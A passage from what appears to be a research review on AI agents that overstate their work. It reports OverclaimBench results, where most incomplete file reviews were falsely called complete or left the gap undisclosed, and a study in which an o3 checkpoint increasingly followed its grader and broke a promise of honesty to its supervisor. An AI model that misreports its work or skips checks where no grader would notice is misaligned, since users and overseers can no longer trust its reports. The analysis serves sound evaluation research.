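OverclaimBench measures one form of claimed work much more exactly. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five tasks that each involved reviewing a folder of files. One task was to plan a software team's work from its backlog, another was to vet a set of mathematical proofs, and the other three were code reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service. Every folder fitted within every model's context window, so an agent could have read everything. The prompt also asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review.

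The researchers then compared the agent's report with its record of commands. They counted a file as opened if the agent received at least one line that appeared in no other file, whether through a direct read, a search or a subagent (a helper the main agent can start). This is lenient, since an agent could read one line of a file and move on. If an agent had missed any files, Claude Opus 4.8 read its report and decided whether the report admitted the gap, didn't mention it or claimed a complete review.

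In 774 of 1,140 runs across twelve models (67.9%), the agent did not open every file. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed the review was complete or did not disclose that it had skipped files. The table gives the results for eight of the models and the overall figures.

| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete reviews: admitted the gap | Incomplete reviews: did not disclose it | Incomplete reviews: claimed completeness |
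|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually left the gap out, while Claude Opus 5 either admitted the gap or denied it. A developer who penalized only false statements might therefore just move a model from one column to the other. Greater capability did not help much either, as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model opened every file almost as often as Claude Fable 5. (Gemini's row is less comparable because it refused the three code reviews.)

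Agents falsely reported 409 reviews as complete. Only 366 reviews were complete, so even if agents reported all of those as complete, more than half of the claims would be false. If a grader accepted every report as true, an agent that opened only some of the files but claimed to have opened them all would get the same reward as one that had, and an agent that admitted a gap would get less. The skip-checking argument describes this situation, in which the reward depends on the claim and not on the reading.

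Each folder contained between one and four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Some of that difference may be because the second group was more careful in general.

In 1,200 further runs on six models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents. The agents covered more files, but a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Delegation also makes the main agent's task harder, because a subagent may say it has read a folder when it has not. They cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on such claims without verifying them.

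OverclaimBench can show that agents often report work they did not do, but not why. It tests finished models, so it cannot separate the effect of reward from the effects of pretraining, imitation or the software that runs the agent. An agent may have lost track of which files it had opened. It may have searched for the important passages, which can be sensible, and then described the search in the words human reviewers generally use. Or training may have rewarded reports that sounded complete. Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoid any inference about intent. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning on hard-to-grade tasks would reveal much more about the cause.

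The benchmark's record of commands shows exactly which files an agent opened, which is one encouraging sign for people who think better grading is the answer. But a developer who used this measure as a reward would probably get agents that print one line of every file. That would stop the false claims without improving the reviews.

### Two predictions about transfer

If exact graders teach a model to check its work, its behavior on a file review depends on what it learned. It may have acquired a general habit of checking, which it would apply to all its work. Or it may have learned to do what the grader rewards, in which case it would check only where a grader would notice an error.

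If every grader in training is exact, the two kinds of model behave alike and get the same reward, so the reward cannot decide between them. They diverge only when some graders are weak. Take the earlier example, with a cost of 0.05 for each check, and suppose that the model discloses any errors it cannot repair. Checking then gains 0.095 per task under the exact grader and loses 0.089 under the weak one. If a share w of the tasks has the weak grader, a model that always checks gains on average

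0.095(1 − w) − 0.089w,

while a model that checks only under the exact grader gains 0.095(1 − w).

The general habit of checking is better than never checking as long as w is below about 0.52, so a model that cannot tell the graders apart should keep checking even when nearly half of them are weak. A model that can tell them apart gains an extra 0.089w per task by skipping the check under the weak ones. With one weak grader in ten, this is about 0.009 per task, a small advantage that training could still amplify over many updates. The second prediction therefore depends on how many weak graders the training includes and whether the model can recognize them.

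Simulations by Soubki and colleagues are consistent with the general form of this argument. The researchers trained a simple table of probabilities with the same kind of group-based update as DeepSeek's. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and traits that correlated negatively became rarer. By this reasoning, a habit that covers all tasks becomes more or less common depending on its average correlation with reward, while a habit that covers only some tasks can survive there even if it would not survive elsewhere.

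### Measuring checking on other tasks

The best test of transfer would be to train a model on exactly graded tasks and count its checks on other kinds of work. Among the experiments described so far, Yeo and colleagues came closest, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 17.1% to 43.5% on TheoremQA and from 2.4% to 19.7% on MMLU-Pro, both outside its training domain. The MMLU-Pro gain probably reflects better formatting as much as better reasoning, because 2.4% is worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test. Reflection markers did not become appreciably more frequent on the benchmarks where the researchers tracked them. Some of the accuracy gain therefore transferred, but training had produced no appreciable increase in checking to transfer.

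After training only on mathematics, DeepSeek's Qwen2.5-32B model also reasoned step by step about programming. This gives a little more support to the idea that the habit is general. But step-by-step reasoning is not the same as checking, and a program can grade answers in both subjects.

Some evidence also suggests that re-checking persists where it helps little. Guo and colleagues say that R1 usually uses fewer tokens on simple questions but still overthinks some of them, and OLMo-3 wrote "wait" more often on grade-school problems than on competition ones. A policy that checked only where it helped would have done the reverse. However, neither model had a direct length penalty to discourage the extra re-checking, so these examples show only that a habit can survive when it is barely penalized.

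### Whether models learn what the grader wants

The second prediction requires a model to notice and respond to its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure this in a version of OpenAI's o3. They used several checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training.

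Telling a model in its prompt what the grader prefers is a poor test, since the model may suspect a trick. The researchers instead changed its beliefs by further training on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one version, the documents said that the grader preferred one style of Python code and that users preferred another. A second copy of the model read documents that said the opposite. If G is the grader, U the users and f the style, the measure is

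R(G prefers f, U prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, U prefers f),

where R is how often the model writes in style f. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. To avoid problems with rates near 0% or 100%, the researchers usually converted the rates to log-odds before subtracting.

The method has to contrast two authorities because a model may assume that users like whatever the grader likes. Højmark and colleagues tested it on versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

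Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, o3 increasingly sided with the grader during training. Its choices between other authorities changed much less. The researchers also tested a higher-stakes choice, in which the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but had to break the promise to complete the task.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
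|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded completion. So its default behaviour looks much like that of a model that expects credit for finishing. But it was willing to be honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded.

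This supports the premise of the second prediction but does not test the prediction itself, because the researchers measured code style and honesty, not checking. The same method could test it if one copy of a model read that graders search the record for tests of the finished work, and another copy read that graders see only the final report. If the second copy checked its work less than the first, checking would depend on what the model expected the grader to notice. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested.

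The effect may not be universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate it by comparing OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not find it. This was a project for a training course, so it deserves less weight than the original study. But Kou's annotators found more revision after reinforcement learning in the same model family. If both results hold for the same model, training can make re-checking more common without making the model follow its grader, as we would expect if re-checking were a general habit. The difference from o3 might come from the amount of training, the size of the model or the variety of tasks, and the replication does not distinguish between these explanations.

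### What varied training favours

Companies now train models on many kinds of task with many kinds of grader. Apollo Research's framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including the pursuit of reward. These strategies get practice on every task, whereas a trick that works on only one kind of task gets less practice as the number of kinds grows.

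*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model. Reward-seeking reasoning that is rare at the start of training can still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. The variety needed, plotted against how common the reasoning is at the start, is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in starting frequency multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

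Variety in the tasks is often used as an argument for expecting reward-seeking, but it applies to checking as well. "Test the work before submitting it" also works on mathematics, code and file reviews. If all the graders were exact, variety would help both strategies, and the one that was more common at the start or easier to learn would have the advantage. That could plausibly be checking, since base models already do some of it. Weak graders favor reward-seeking, because a model that works out what each grader rewards can skip the checks that don't increase its reward. Variety in the quality of the graders is therefore probably bad for checking, though variety in the tasks is not necessarily so.

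### Habits that training leaves behind

In online discussions of these results, some people dispute that models pursue reward flexibly. They think overselling and unfinished work are closer to reflexes that earned reward during training and now appear in settings where they help no one. They argue that an agent trying to please its judge would change its behaviour once it knew what the judge wanted, but when a user tells an agent that false reports of success are unwelcome, the agent will agree and then write another one.

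Greenblatt's observations partly fit this view. His prompts against early stopping often failed, although he eventually found some that greatly reduced it. He attributes most of the behaviour to a mixture of motivations that did well in training rather than a single goal. Other observations fit less well. His agents gave excuses to AI reviewers but responded much more readily when a human user hinted that something was missing, so they distinguished between audiences. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles a drive to do well in training and evaluation. The late o3 checkpoint also behaved very differently when its beliefs about the grader changed, which is hard to explain as a reflex.

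Both accounts may be right, for different models and settings. The o3 checkpoint had no safety training and was tested on coding tasks similar to those in its training. People who favour the reflex view are mostly describing released models in everyday use.

If checking is a reflex too, it should appear on tasks that resemble the ones where it earned reward, whoever is grading, and be missing elsewhere. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash fit this pattern. It was among the ten models in the command-line study, where agents checked their first complete solution 99.53% of the time on average, so no single model can have fallen much below 95%. In OverclaimBench, the same model left files unopened in 67 of 100 runs and misled the reader in 57 of those. It often did not compare its list of files with what it had opened, a check that would have taken a few seconds.

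The results also fit grader sensitivity, since a test suite would have exposed a broken program and a reader would probably not have noticed an unopened file. A simpler explanation is that a failing program prints an error message, while nothing alerts an agent to a file it has not opened. The two studies also used different software to run the model, and the command-line study used a generous definition of a check.

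The accounts differ most in what they imply for better grading. If checking is a reflex, developers would need good graders for every type of work where they want checks, because the habit would not spread far from the tasks where the model learned it. If checking depends on sensitivity to the grader, a few good graders might encourage it more widely, provided the model believes the rest of its work will be inspected as carefully. But the checks would then be least reliable where the model correctly concludes that nobody will look.
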